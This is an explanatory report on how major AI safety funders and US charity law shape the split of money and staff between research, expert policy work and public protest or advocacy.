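# How funders shape the balance of inside and outside AI safety work

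## Inside work, outside work and the funders of AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. AI companies and governments do part of this work, and nonprofits do much of the rest. These nonprofits range from research institutes and training programmes to think tanks and, since 2023, protest groups. Most of them depend on grants, and a small number of very rich donors supply most of the money. Those donors have mainly funded research, training and expert policy work, and have given much less to protest and mass campaigning.

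People in the field often call the two sides of this split the "inside game" and the "outside game". Inside work tries to change AI development through people who already hold power, by doing research for companies and governments, giving expert advice, briefing officials in private or placing staff in their offices. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, hired technical staff away from leading AI companies to evaluate models for the government, according to *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* in the online publication Transformer. Outside work relies on public pressure through mass communication, constituent organising, campaigns against companies and protest. In 2025 Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. He had found an earlier one-day protest too easy to ignore, and told Transformer that you pressure a company "by coming every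 day, by actually being annoying". Most AI groups avoid civil disobedience, meaning deliberate, open and nonviolent law-breaking.

Professional advocacy lies between inside and outside work. Paid staff make the case for a policy to lawmakers or journalists, without a mass membership behind them. The AI Policy Institute belongs in this group because it commissions opinion polls on AI regulation and uses the results in the policy debate, but doesn't organise the public.

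Writers draw the line between inside and outside work in different places. *The invisible side of AI governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts press work, statements and open letters as the outsider game and keeps "insider" for work within ministerial cabinets and international bodies. By that definition, a lot of professional advocacy is outside work. The post also argues that the AI safety community pays too little attention to insider work, whereas Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, concluded that most AI safety advocacy had been insider-focused. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the first starts from what people write about on LessWrong, where visible work gets more discussion, and the second is about what advocates do.

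### How a grant comes about

In the simplest case, an applicant sends a foundation a proposal, programme staff who know the field study it and recommend a grant, and the owner of the money approves or refuses it. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest AI safety grantmaker. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, staff instead find most grantees themselves, with occasional open calls for proposals.

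A staff member called the investigator talks to a promising person or organisation and writes a short note, and a senior colleague has to agree that the idea deserves more time. The investigation then typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the prospective grantee's time. A longer write-up goes to the investigator's manager and senior leadership, who decide whether to give "conditional approval". If they do, Coefficient sends a formal recommendation to the body that holds the money, which runs legal checks and makes its own decision. Renewals skip some of these steps, and certain senior staff can make "discretionary" grants from a small pool without the standard approvals.

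The most important holder of the money is Good Ventures, the philanthropy of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that the couple chose to work with partners instead of hiring their own foundation staff. Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* uses the phrase "outsourced foundation staff" for this arrangement. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* also lists other payers, namely a public charity, donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose donors have irrevocably given the money away but can still recommend grants from it) and an "action fund" in the US tax category 501(c)(4), which may lobby freely.

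The adviser and the owner are therefore separate bodies and can disagree, but any disagreement is likely to affect a grant before Coefficient Giving conditionally approves it. According to one published figure, over 99.5% of the grants it conditionally approved went on to receive funding, and most of the exceptions came at the grantee's own request. That figure covers only grants that had already passed every internal check, so it doesn't show how often the two disagreed earlier. The people doing the checking also know the donors well. Tuna chairs the board of the company that employs the grant investigators, and Moskovitz sits on it.

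Older rules made this explicit. Open Philanthropy once asked that at least 90% of a programme officer's grantmaking go to grants that Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, then one of its leaders, could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. Up to 40% could go to grants that the two could imagine supporting but might not find persuasive, and up to 10% could go to grants that did not have to pass either test. A still earlier rule, from when Open Philanthropy was a project within the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave Good Ventures the final call but let staff approach other donors if they thought it had decided wrongly.

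A disagreement between Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy's staff became public in 2024, when Good Ventures withdrew from a handful of sub-causes that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and stopped expanding into new ones by default. Staff had wanted to explore whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration. Good Ventures did not plan to fund that work, so Open Philanthropy publicly invited other donors to get in touch. Good Ventures later became willing to consider research on digital minds again, along with a wider range of recommendations on right-of-centre AI policy. Before then, staff had warned that they would set a higher bar for any grant likely to draw on the donors' limited time and attention. Staff don't recommend grants that fall below such a bar, so those grants can't appear among the ones the donors refused.

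The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises the giving of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses a different procedure. For each organisation's application, evaluators called recommenders (twelve of them in 2025) state how much good the next dollar would do at each possible grant size. Tallinn does the same for the recommenders, stating how valuable it would be to let each one allocate the next dollar. Software combines these valuations into suggested grants, which Tallinn can then adjust.

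At Coefficient, a normal grant needs approval from everyone along a chain, while in Tallinn's process a few enthusiastic recommenders can secure a grant that the others have little interest in. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives an example. It lists a recommendation of $1,607,000, most of it conditional on matching gifts from other donors, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations and now an advocate of halting the race to superintelligence. Of that sum, $1,561,000 came from a track with three recommenders, and only $46,000 from the main track with six. Tallinn's process would probably be better for divisive applicants, which presumably include protest groups, but they would still need a donor who wants to fund protest.

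### The main funders and their size

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reported that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, which include global health, farm animal welfare and housing. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million of this, so Good Ventures supplied roughly four-fifths. The letter gives no total for AI, but it reports that funding for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The publicly listed grants of Coefficient's AI fund and a related fund for catastrophic risks total roughly $400 million for 2025, and unlisted grants would add to that. By May 2026, Coefficient's AI teams expected to move about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money into AI that year.

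No other funder comes close to Coefficient's AI grants, at least for 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $34.92 million from its 2025 round, less than a tenth of Coefficient's listed total. A dominant funder is a donor so large in a field that its refusal usually decides whether a kind of work exists at scale, and Good Ventures is the obvious candidate.

The Future of Life Institute gives grants and also campaigns in its own name. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months.

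Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give and directed over $60 million in 2025. It has some ties to the dominant funder, Coefficient Giving, which gave it early operating support (Coefficient Giving 2025). Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, which Giving What We Can had offered on its platform.

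The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave small grants to individuals and new projects. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that the LTFF has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, which is about what Tallinn gave in the 2025 round alone. The LTFF's managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing it. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, starts with about $1 million. Lightcone Commons, a new scheme that has adopted Tallinn's procedure, will distribute most of the remaining balance. *Closing the LTFF* lists both Tallinn and Moskovitz among the participants in its first round of $15 million to $25 million, so some of Moskovitz's money will now reach AI projects without going through Coefficient's chain of approvals.

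Manifund is a small, open platform that moved about $6 million in 2025. It is known for regranting, in which a donor hands part of a budget to independent people who choose the grants.

### From the first grants to the first protests

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* lists a $1.2 million grant to that institute in August 2015. Berger recalls that very few philanthropists took the subject seriously then, and the money went mostly to early research centres and programmes that brought new people into the field. A shortage of talent and clear strategy held the funders back at first. The Long-Term Future Fund followed in 2017. Tallinn's fund distributed about $2 million in its first round in 2019 and about $42 million over two rounds in 2023, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF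 Grant & Application Announcements*.

For most of 2022 the field had a second very large donor, the FTX Future Fund, which disappeared when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed that November. ChatGPT came out the same month, and in 2023 the first groups formed to demand a pause in AI development. On 29 September 2023 protesters gathered at Meta's building in San Francisco. The pause organiser Holly Elmore and Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, were both there. jacobjacob brought the two together in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* because even someone well inside the community could still be unsure what to think of such protests.

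Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 and turned its programme areas into funds that other donors can join. Protests had become more common by then, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a rally outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. *Closing the LTFF* reports that by August 2026 there was significant interest among funders in how to use billions of dollars of philanthropic money from employees of AI companies.

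### Did funders produce the mix?

Funders had been building research groups and fellowships for most of a decade before anyone could apply for money to organise an AI protest. This may explain most of the imbalance in favour of inside work. In 2015 the people who worried about AI were largely researchers and the public had barely heard of the problem, so a donor who funded the best applicants would have ended up funding inside work even without any view about protest. Temperament may have mattered too. Transformer reported that Elmore, who went on to lead PauseAI US, has said its protests are often very small because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

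But the proposals that funders receive can't fully explain their portfolios, because funders helped to create the applicants. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to students connected with Stanford for a side project, a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The project became MATS, whose first cohort had five fellows. MATS now trains several cohorts a year, each of around 100 fellows, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. People like these staff the organisations that receive later grants. Berger also writes that many of Coefficient Giving's best grants became possible only after its staff had recruited a founder or, in effect, incubated an organisation.

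Open Philanthropy also has experience funding movements. Outside AI, it made early grants to the campaign for more housing in American cities, including support for the campaign's first national conference, when the cause had almost no organisers. Those small grants made it the movement's biggest funder. So a general inability to fund advocates is a poor explanation for its AI portfolio. There may have been no good candidates in AI, or staff and donors may have judged public campaigning a worse bet there than in housing. The list of grants is consistent with either explanation.

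Funders sometimes narrow what they will support without judging tactics. In *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's outgoing lead explains that many of the most exciting grants carried legal or reputational risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. The legally awkward grants included those for work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy, and those to individuals and for-profit companies. Over time the lead began "shaping what I was willing to consider" around the charity's operational limits. This is one person's account of one small fund, and it doesn't mention protest, but it is first-hand evidence of a grantmaker limiting what it would fund before turning down any applicant.

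Applicants adjust as well. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that the number of people who try to found an organisation isn't fixed, because most of them are weighing months of uncertain fundraising against a secure job. The argument is about AI safety projects in general, but it should also apply to campaign groups. A would-be organiser who expects no funding takes the job and never applies. Public grant lists omit these people as well as rejected applicants, so they are weak evidence about whether funders cause the balance between inside and outside work. Better evidence would come from comparing how donors with different preferences choose among the same applicants, or from comparing campaign groups before and after a new donor arrived.

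## How much money and staff go to research, policy and public advocacy

Nobody publishes a running total of AI safety funding and staff by tactic. The available sources are a few headcounts, some funders' own totals and several grant databases, all of which define their categories differently. They show that research gets much more than advocacy and that protest gets very little. The size of the gap between research and advocacy depends on who and what is counted.

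### Counting people

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who then ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, counted 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates working on AI governance in the United States, a ratio of about 3.6 to 1. He sorted staff by the job titles he found on organisations' public websites, with some help from LinkedIn. A "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" counted as a researcher, and a "communications director" or "government relations associate" as an advocate. He divided managers' time according to what their teams did, and allocated operations and fundraising staff in proportion to each organisation's mix of work. He was confident that the true ratio by this method lay between 3 and 4.

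Green-Lowe's count covers only governance, so it leaves out technical alignment researchers. It also leaves out government employees, most professors and students, and organisations that mainly recruit, raise funds or run conferences. Some of his other exclusions affect the ratio more. He omitted all 22 staff of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, because governance research wasn't obviously their main job. He omitted researchers based in Britain, even where their work seemed to apply to American policy. He also omitted the ten staff of his own group, because he expected them to need new jobs soon.

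He never published the list of names. He explained that many AI policy organisations value a low profile and that a public list would distract from his argument, though he offered to show it to individuals with a specific question. Outsiders therefore can't check how he classified any given person, and he admitted to making a "snap judgment" about who worked on AI governance at all. He also had an interest in the result, since his advocacy group was short of money. That is a good reason to test how much the ratio changes under other assumptions, but it doesn't mean he miscounted, and leaving out Epoch and the British researchers made the gap look smaller.

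| Change to Green-Lowe's count | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Add his own ten staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Add Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Add the 64 British researchers he names | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| Treat a tenth of researchers' time as advocacy, at half the effectiveness | 182.25 | 65.9 | 2.8 |

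The ratio of 4.8 is probably too high, because 20 of the 64 British researchers work at Apollo Research, which mostly tests AI models, and Green-Lowe excluded technical work elsewhere. Without them the ratio is 4.4. The ratio of 2.8 comes from an adjustment that Green-Lowe proposed and considered somewhat generous to researchers. He halved the value of their advocacy because people who pitch to lawmakers a few times a year get little practice. Applying that adjustment and counting his own ten staff gives 2.4, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

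A more serious limitation for comparing inside and outside work is that his "advocates" do both. A government relations associate who meets congressional staff in private is doing inside work, and a communications director is usually doing professional advocacy. The ratio compares people who study AI policy with people who try to win support for it, so it gives almost no information about protest or constituent organising.

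A second headcount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), covers the whole world and includes technical work. It estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work. Its table of non-technical organisations adds up to 489 people, of whom 79 work at organisations tagged "advocacy". That is about 7% of the whole field, or 5.2 other non-technical staff for each advocate. Excluding the European, British and American government bodies and the two AI companies on the list lowers the ratio to 3.9, which appears to confirm Green-Lowe's 3.6.

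This confirmation is weaker than it looks, because the two counts classify advocates differently. The larger count includes The Future Society, a policy organisation with 18 staff, under advocacy, whereas Green-Lowe counted some of its staff as researchers. Moving that organisation from advocacy to research raises the ratio from 3.9 to 5.3. The table also lists 20 full-time staff for PauseAI, the international protest and organising group. Its budget would have covered less than $10,000 a year for each of them, so the figure must include volunteers or people from PauseAI US, a separate organisation. The table's author worked from team pages, LinkedIn and published output, and described the final numbers as intuitive guesses.

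### Counting money

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has the most complete list of funders. Its entries for 2025 total about $566 million, 72% of it from Coefficient Giving. Expected funding for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, with Coefficient's share falling to 54% as other donors arrive. Both totals are rough because some money appears in two rows and several entries are estimates. The bulletin also sorts money by donor rather than by purpose. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, has the second-largest entry for 2026, at $250 million. By November it had not published a list of the AI grants it was finalising in June.

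Tax filings don't fill the gap yet, because many American nonprofits can file Form 990, the annual return that lists their grants, for 2025 as late as November 2026, and returns for 2026 don't exist. Manifund's *Trace* combines such returns with funders' own lists. According to *Announcing Trace*, the database launched with $2.8 billion of AI safety funding across more than 4,500 grants, and by November the total was $3.5 billion. Users can break the money down by cause, but a cause such as "AI safety" covers both research labs and protest groups. AI assigns most of the tags, and Manifund warns that they may be wrong. Where a funder doesn't report its giving, Trace uses an estimate. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools several donors' money to fill urgent gaps, Trace itemises only 9% of an estimated $47 million.

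The best available breakdown therefore comes from the dominant funder's own statements. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a combined figure for technical safety, security and field-building, meaning the training and recruitment of people for the field. Coefficient Giving had earlier published a figure for technical safety research alone. The table below follows these rules:

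- Money counts in the year when Coefficient committed it, even if the grantee spends it later.
- Grants stay in the category that Coefficient chose.
- The figure for security and field-building is the combined total minus technical research, so it assumes that both documents define technical research in the same way.
- PauseAI's row covers spending from all its donors and is there for scale.

| Kind of work | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
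|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | $46M | $157M | no separate figure |
| Security and field-building | about $122M | about $194M | no separate figure |
| Both rows above combined | $168M | $351M | over $1B expected |
| Policy research and professional advocacy | no total published | no total published | no total published |
| PauseAI (average per year) | under $0.2M | under $0.2M | under $0.2M |

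Technical research grew from 27% to 45% of the combined total in one year. The table has no figure for policy, the row that matters most for the balance between inside and outside work. Subtracting the $351 million from the $409 million in Coefficient's two public grant lists for 2025 leaves $58 million, but this isn't a measure of policy funding because the lists also cover other catastrophic risks and omit some grants.

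The one field-wide guess at the missing figure comes from *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gaps*, a review by Dickens commissioned by the think tank Rethink Priorities. Its summary puts funding for "implementation" at less than 10% of funding for research. Implementation includes drafting legislation and briefing officials, so much of it is inside work. Dickens says in the main text that he made no serious attempt to measure the split between research and advocacy. He also cites Green-Lowe's headcount as evidence that advocacy is neglected, so his guess isn't independent support for that headcount.

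### Epoch AI and PauseAI

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22,732,096 in general support from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes write that everything PauseAI had achieved since 2023 cost under $600,000. That one grant to a research group was more than 37 times what PauseAI, the largest international pause group, had spent in three years.

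The comparison sets a grant for the future against past spending, and the grant probably isn't the whole award. Coefficient Giving describes a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch. A third of that is $22.7 million, so the October entry looks like the first instalment. The full renewal is about 113 times what PauseAI spent over three years. A fairer comparison covers roughly the same past period for both groups. Epoch lists about $23.2 million from Coefficient between February 2023 and July 2026, again more than 38 times PauseAI's spending.

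Epoch is also an unusually clear example of a research group. It says it doesn't lobby or recommend policies, and it publishes data on AI progress that anyone can use, including companies and campaigners. Over the same period, PauseAI's work included setting up national groups in more than 15 countries, a conference at the European Parliament and a protest in London with 300 participants. Volunteers did much of this, and their time doesn't appear in a budget. Epoch has to pay for computing and for specialists who could work for AI companies. One of its 2026 grants was $600,000 for computing alone, as much as PauseAI's entire three-year budget. The difference in money is therefore larger than the difference in effort. The funding gap is still very large, and da Rui and Fournes, who were raising money when they wrote, take it as a measure of how neglected their work is.

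### What the totals leave out

Some grants are missing from public lists, which makes research funding look smaller than it is. In mid-October, Coefficient Giving's public lists for 2026 showed about $287 million, although it had committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building in August alone. Manifund points out that the missing grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation; more than $70 million for the research lab Redwood Research; and $10 million for an institute that will bring mathematicians into AI safety. Anyone who classified the public lists would have missed these three grants, which put $240 million into mostly technical research.

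Spending inside AI companies has the same effect. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which adds up giving by the main funds, leaves out company spending, academic grants and individual donations. Headcounts can also miss company staff. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put Google DeepMind's technical safety staff at 30, but a commenter replied that the team had more than 40 people. The author agreed that he might be undercounting company staff, partly because some of them work on safety only part of the time.

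Grant databases also miss some advocacy funding. They don't usually record gifts to candidates and political committees, and they can leave out company money for advocacy groups. In 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Counting that gift would greatly change the total for any small advocacy category. Some policy groups also prefer not to appear on lists of AI safety organisations, which is why Green-Lowe withheld his list. Privacy requests can affect any kind of grant. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) noted in *April 2023*, a payout report from the Long-Term Future Fund, that 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, had asked for their grants not to be reported publicly. The fund had paid out about $12 million in that period, so more than a tenth of its money went to work that readers couldn't classify.

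Adding up organisations' totals can also count the same money twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own, so some of the same money may appear in both organisations' totals. The same can happen with a recipient's announcement. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the backers of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, and each of them may list its own part of the sum. Timing also affects the totals. A table of commitments would put all $25.6 million of the BlueDot grant in 2025, while a table of spending would put most of it in later years.

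Regranting makes the final use of money harder to see, because a donor's record may show only a transfer to a regranting programme. For example, one of Manifund's regrantors put $85,000 towards a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI. The film counts as outside work because it is mass communication for the general public, but a database that recorded only the first transfer would miss it.

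### Sorting the same grants differently

Even a complete list wouldn't show how much goes to each kind of work, because many organisations do several kinds and receive general support, which they can spend on any of them. The Center for AI Safety appears in both tables of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, with five technical staff and five in advocacy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute appears as a technical organisation that closed in 2024 and as an advocacy organisation founded in 2024, though it is one institute that changed its strategy. The record of a general grant made before the change can't show how much of the money eventually paid for advocacy.

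Grant titles give only limited information about how the money was used. Open Philanthropy funded some work that it openly called advocacy. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a list of its AI grants up to mid-2025, includes one to the Australian group Good Ancestors Policy for "Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy". The title doesn't show whether the grant paid for private briefings or public campaigns, or how much of the work concerned AI.

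22tom (2024), in *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, sorted Coefficient's grants mostly by name and acknowledged errors. By late October 2024 he had found $28 million of technical safety grants for that year, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks, which are tests of what AI models can do. He projected that technical funding excluding those tests would end the year more than 80% below its 2022 level. His $28 million was about three-fifths of the $46 million that Coefficient later reported for technical work in 2024. Grants from the last two months of the year and late publication could explain much of the difference, as could a broader definition of "technical".

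The choice of categories can even reverse the apparent balance of funding. *GiveWell for AI Safety* divides the field into "guarding" and "robustness". Guarding means checks that stop companies from building or releasing a model before it is safe, including both technical evaluations and advocacy for a pause. Robustness means techniques that make the models themselves safer. Under this scheme, the evaluation grants that 22tom found would be in the same category as PauseAI, and most of Open Philanthropy's technical funding in 2024 would count as guarding. These categories are sensible for sorting work by its purpose but useless for comparing inside and outside work.

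The share of funding that goes to advocacy also depends on which grants count as AI safety. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes a group of philanthropies funding work on AI and democracy, workers' rights, journalism and education. Most lists of AI safety funding leave such grants out because they aren't mainly about catastrophic risk. Including them could considerably raise the share for public-interest advocacy, even if no AI safety funder had changed its view of protest.

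### When a low share means neglect

Green-Lowe argued that the ratio was wrong as well as lopsided. He reasoned that research on AI policy changes what companies do only if someone takes it to lawmakers, so researchers are support staff for advocates, and their value depends on how many advocates they support. A surveyor is worth having on a building site with a thousand workers, but on a site with only two workers, neither should be a full-time surveyor. He reported meeting at least five congressional offices in December 2024 that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers, a point that took no new research to explain.

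This argument depends on how much research increases each advocate's effectiveness. Suppose that total influence is the number of advocates, A, multiplied by the effectiveness of each, and that effectiveness is proportional to R^b, where R is the number of researchers. For a fixed number of staff, influence is greatest when R/A equals b. A ratio of 3.6 researchers per advocate would then be right only if doubling the researchers made every advocate about twelve times as effective, which is very hard to believe. If research has diminishing returns, b is below 1 and there should be more advocates than researchers, as Green-Lowe concluded.

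But the model assumes that research has no effect except through advocates. Technical research can reach AI companies directly when their own staff adopt it, and governments now employ people to read policy papers. The more research works through these routes, the higher the right ratio becomes. Dickens is sceptical of these routes and argues that research reduces risk only if companies and governments adopt it, which takes sustained advocacy. Someone who expects companies to adopt good safety techniques voluntarily could see no problem with a ratio of 3.6. The headcount isn't enough to tell which view is right, whether advocates would succeed, or whether a badly run campaign would do harm.

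Advocacy's share of funding can also be low for reasons unrelated to a funder's opinion of it. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. That would take 150 grants the size of PauseAI's average annual budget. A funder with few people to investigate proposals will tend to prefer organisations that can absorb large sums, and in AI safety those are mostly research groups. Small research projects would lose out for the same reason.

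This explanation has limits, because funders in the field have made small grants when they wanted to. Manifund reports that by November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,276 grants, averaging about $7,200, to small projects and to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity. Coefficient supports that work and sends applicants to it. If small budgets were the only obstacle, a similar scheme could pay for local organisers.

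## What United States charity law lets funders pay for

American tax law may be another reason advocacy gets so little money, but some of the limits that funders present as legal are their own choices. Many foundations' grant agreements forbid spending the money on any attempt to influence legislation. Alliance for Justice's *How Can Foundations Support Policy Change* (2021), a guide for grantmakers, calls this language overly restrictive, because the law doesn't require it in grants to public charities. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, explained in a 2004 letter of general information to a charity that a foundation needs such a clause only if the grantee isn't a public charity.

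A 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. The category includes public charities, which usually draw on many sources of money, and private foundations, which usually depend on one donor or family. The restrictions on 501(c)(3) organisations concern lobbying, election campaigns and organised law-breaking.

### How much a charity may lobby

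A public charity may lobby as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of its work. "Substantial" has no fixed definition, so the law offers an optional spending test with exact limits, the 501(h) election. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity that chooses this test may spend on lobbying a percentage of its yearly spending on charitable purposes: 20% of the first $500,000, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a maximum allowance of $1 million. It may use at most a quarter of that allowance for grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators, according to Political Law Briefing (2026).

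For a charity that spends $2 million a year, the four steps come to $100,000, $75,000, $50,000 and $25,000. It may therefore spend up to $250,000 on lobbying, of which at most $62,500 can be grassroots lobbying. If it spent $300,000 on meetings with legislators, it would owe a 25% tax on the extra $50,000, or $12,500. A charity that lobbies too much over a four-year period can lose its tax exemption.

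| Yearly spending | Lobbying allowance | Grassroots part, at most | Grassroots part as share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 | 5% |
| $2 million | $250,000 | $62,500 | 3.1% |
| $10 million | $650,000 | $162,500 | 1.6% |
| $50 million | $1 million | $250,000 | 0.5% |

The test is generous to small groups but restrictive for large ones. Congress set its dollar limits in 1976 and did not index them for inflation. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes that some larger organisations therefore prefer the vague "substantial part" standard.

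### What counts as lobbying

These limits matter less than they seem to, because the law defines lobbying narrowly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* defines direct lobbying as a communication with a legislator, a legislator's staff or another official who helps to shape legislation. The communication must refer to specific legislation and take a view on it. Grassroots lobbying is a communication with the public that does both and also encourages people to act, for example by asking them to contact a legislator, printing a legislator's phone number or naming undecided legislators.

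Without that encouragement, even an open endorsement of a bill usually isn't grassroots lobbying. A call to action isn't either if it doesn't concern specific legislation. In one of the regulation's examples, a pamphlet includes a coupon for readers to send to their legislators that says "I support a drug-free America". This isn't lobbying, because people don't widely identify the slogan with a particular bill. In a companion example, the pamphlet asks readers to support "the President's plan for a drug-free America", which is lobbying because the phrase is already widely used for a pending bill. By this reasoning, a postcard asking Congress to pause AI probably wouldn't be lobbying unless people widely identified the phrase with a bill or the charity was backing a specific proposal of its own. A treaty counts as legislation only once the President's representative begins to negotiate it.

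Pressure on companies isn't lobbying, because companies don't pass laws. A charity could sponsor a lawful vigil outside Google DeepMind's offices to ask the company to stop building more powerful models, without using any of its lobbying allowance. Commenting on a government agency's regulations doesn't use any either.

The definition of lobbying favours research by exempting "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research", which may take a side if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion. A think tank can publish a study that supports a pending bill and names the undecided senators without any of the cost counting as lobbying. It loses the exemption if it uses the study to tell readers to write to those senators. Technical advice that a legislative committee has requested in writing is also exempt. An expert can therefore argue for a bill without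 using any of the lobbying allowance, while a rally where the organisers ask people to phone Congress about the same bill uses up the smaller, grassroots part of it.

The IRS presumes that a paid advertisement is grassroots lobbying if it appears in the mass media in the two weeks before a vote on a highly publicised bill, takes a view on the bill's general subject, and either mentions the bill or encourages people to contact legislators. The unpaid time of volunteers who collect signatures doesn't count as lobbying spending, but the cost of training them and printing the petitions does. Charities also get more lenient treatment when they write to their own members.

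### The stricter rule for private foundations

A private foundation has no lobbying allowance. Under the U.S. Code's *Taxes on Taxable Expenditures*, it owes a 20% tax on any payment for lobbying, and a further 100% if it doesn't correct the payment in time. A manager who knowingly approved the payment can also owe 5%.

But a foundation may support a charity that lobbies, as long as it doesn't earmark the grant for lobbying by agreeing, in writing or orally, that the charity will use it that way. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* gives the example of a charity that tells a foundation that a small part of its work is lobbying the state legislature to change mental health law. The foundation gives it general support and owes no tax, even if the charity later spends the grant on that lobbying.

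A foundation can also pay for a specific project that includes lobbying, as long as its grant is no larger than the non-lobbying part of the project's budget. It doesn't have to check who pays for the lobbying. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012) gives the example of a $200,000 project with $20,000 set aside for lobbying. A $150,000 grant is within the limit, but a $200,000 grant exceeds the $180,000 non-lobbying budget by $20,000. The foundation would owe 20% tax on the excess, or $4,000.

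New campaign groups can be harder to fund because many young projects use fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity takes a project under its own legal status. Alliance for Justice's *The Project Grant Rule* (2023) warns that the protection for general support doesn't cover these projects, so a foundation has to use the project rule and review a budget. It also has to respond to what it learns later. In another of the regulation's examples, a charity budgets half of a $100,000 project for lobbying but spends $90,000 on lobbying. The foundation knows this but still pays its second $40,000 instalment. The charity does the same again, and $30,000 of that instalment becomes taxable. Foundations can still fund campaign groups under these rules, but doing so takes more work than funding a laboratory.

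### Routes around the limits

A donor who wants to pay for unlimited lobbying can give to a 501(c)(4) organisation. The IRS ruled in *Rev. Rul. 68-656* (1968) that such a group may take one side of a controversial subject and seek changes in the law. According to the Congressional Research Service (2010), a 501(c)(4) may also campaign in elections, as long as that isn't its primary activity. A 501(c)(3) may not take part in election campaigns at all.

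A donor can't deduct a gift to a 501(c)(4), so a dollar of lobbying funded this way costs the donor more than a dollar of research. A private foundation may make a grant to a 501(c)(4), but it has to monitor the spending and make all reasonable efforts to keep the money out of lobbying. In practice, a donor who wants to fund lobbying has to set that money aside before giving the rest to a foundation. One of the entities that pay Coefficient Giving's grants is a 501(c)(4) action fund, so Coefficient Giving already has a legal way to fund lobbying.

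Donors can also spend their own money, personally or through a limited liability company they own. The limits on charities don't apply to such a company because it has no charitable exemption, but donors get no charitable deduction when they use it to lobby. Election law governs gifts to candidates and political committees, and it caps gifts to a candidate but not gifts to committees that spend independently of candidates.

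Donor-advised funds are much closer to foundations, and the donor can't take the money back to pay for politics. The U.S. Code's *Taxes on taxable distributions* imposes a tax on grants from these funds to individuals or for non-charitable purposes. The fund's sponsor, the charity that runs it, must monitor how grants to organisations that aren't public charities are spent. A donor-advised fund can support a charity that holds lawful rallies, but it can't directly pay a hunger striker's living costs or an independent alignment researcher. The ban on grants to individuals therefore gives research no advantage over protest.

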